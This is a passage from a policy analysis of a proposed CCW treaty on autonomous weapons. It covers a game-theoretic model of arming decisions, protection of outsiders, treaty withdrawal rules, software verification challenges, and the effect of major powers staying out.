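A binding treaty could help most between rivals who would field a risky weapon only in response to each other. In the model with invented numbers, where the weapon has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, each state does better to arm if it thinks its rival is more than about 31 percent likely to arm. If a treaty lowers each state's estimate from 40 percent to 20 percent, neither will arm, even without the threat of punishment. A public promise, a national law against the weapons and regular exchanges between officers could all help lower that estimate.

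Compliance with the treaty is harder to secure when the chance of escape is only 5 percent, because each state then gains by arming whatever its rival does. Suppose a state thinks its rival will cheat with probability c. If the state complies, it loses 40c on average. If it cheats, it expects 5(1 − c) − 4.5c, minus the penalty it expects for breaking the treaty. Complying is therefore better only if the expected penalty is above 5 + 30.5c. This threshold is 5 if the state is sure its rival will comply, about 8 if it sees a 10 percent chance of cheating, and about 12.6 if it sees a 25 percent chance.

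A penalty of 20 would mean an expected penalty of 8 only if a state that cheated had a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Other states might impose sanctions or stop supplying arms, but they would first need evidence of a violation.

The treaty adds little if the weapons are so likely to escape control that no state would build them even if a rival did. It can still stop a government that has misjudged the risk, or give that government's lawyers and officers a reason to object.

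### Protecting outsiders and binding later governments

A treaty can also protect people whose safety the weapon's owner does not consider. In the same model, a weapon with a 15 percent chance of escape is not worth fielding first if its owner bears all the harm, but becomes worth it if half the harm falls on outsiders. If a treaty obliged the owner to compensate them fully, fielding the weapon first would again not be worth it. The GGE's report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but France said governments still have to work out how to apply accountability in practice.

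A ban would help neutral neighbours even without compensation. At present, a country hit by a stray drone has to argue that the attack itself was unlawful. Under a treaty, it could also argue that the other state should never have had a drone its commanders could not control.

The third benefit is that a protocol to the CCW would be harder to abandon than a national policy. France's renunciation of fully autonomous weapons began as a speech by a defence minister, and a later minister could withdraw it in another speech. A state that leaves the convention has to give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. These rules address the worry that a government will change its mind under pressure, when the weapons look most useful.

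Governments can still leave a ban while they are at peace. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They had given up mines when they felt safer. A ban on autonomous weapons could also lose members if an enemy that had not joined began to deploy such weapons successfully.

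### Checking what the software does

An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it can extend its own mission. The owner would have to show the inspector the software, and Turkey has already objected on the record to sharing source code. If a trained neural network makes some of the decisions, the inspector would need to test the drone as well as read its code, and tests can miss rare behaviour.

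Inspectors would then have to confirm that the drones in service run the program they examined. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a sample of drones. But an army could load a different version after the inspectors leave and restore the approved one before their next visit.

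Hardware is easier to check than software. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna for an abort signal or a separate timer that disarms the warhead, and can estimate its range from the fuel tank. Ukrainian analysts learned from wreckage that some V2U drones had no external communications hardware. Rules about such parts could limit the harm from a wrong decision by the software, though inspectors could not tell from the parts what the software would decide.

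If a drone recorded its orders, its position and the reasons for each target during an attack, investigators could later establish whether it had left the area its commander set. The owner might withhold or forge the records, and an explosion can destroy them. Even so, dropping traceability from the GGE's report removed one of the more practical ways to check a ban.

Some arms treaties have no inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has lasted since 1995 without a verification system. But doctors can recognise injuries from a blinding laser, whereas a tank destroyed by version B looks the same as one destroyed by a human pilot.

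How much verification matters depends on who is right about the weapons' usefulness. If France was right in 2016, few states will be tempted to cheat and a treaty needs little verification. If Pakistan is right that the weapons benefit their owners, more states will be tempted, and it matters much more that Pakistan's own proposal lacks a verification method. In September the United States suggested voluntary exchanges about how each state applies IHL to these weapons, partly to build confidence. Such exchanges might reassure a government that would prefer not to arm, but they would do little to stop one that had already decided to cheat.

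### A treaty without the leading military powers

Singapore warned the preparatory meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using autonomous weapons stayed out. This is certainly true of reassurance, which depends on a state's rivals joining. Poland would learn nothing about Russian intentions from a promise by Brazil. Pakistan would gain little security from a treaty without India, which asked in September for more time to deliberate and for others to recognise that states face "different security realities".

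Joining could also leave a state worse armed than an enemy that had not joined. Under the CCW's general rules, a state bound by a protocol must still observe it towards other members during a war, but towards a non-member only if that state also accepts and applies it. Ukraine would therefore not have to observe a ban on use against Russia unless Russia accepted and applied the ban too. This may help explain why Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, as LB.ua reports, while it was experimenting with such drones itself. A ban on development would be harder to suspend, because an army that had obeyed it would start the war without the weapons.

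A treaty without the leading powers could still affect the arms trade. Most states buy much of their equipment from abroad, so manufacturers would lose customers if 100 governments could no longer buy a weapon that changes its own mission. If some members of an alliance joined, the others would also have a reason to keep such weapons out of joint operations. These effects would slow the spread of the weapons, but least in the United States and Russia, whose large arms industries also supply their own armies.

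States that want a strong ban could also negotiate it outside the CCW, where no single government could block the text. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa and Russia both warned in September against moving the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere. By then 70 of the 128 CCW parties had declared their support for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, which is still far from consensus. A treaty made without the United States and Russia will not bind the armies that most worry the states seeking a strong ban, but if those states wait for the two countries to agree, they may have to accept a text as weak as the one of 4 September.
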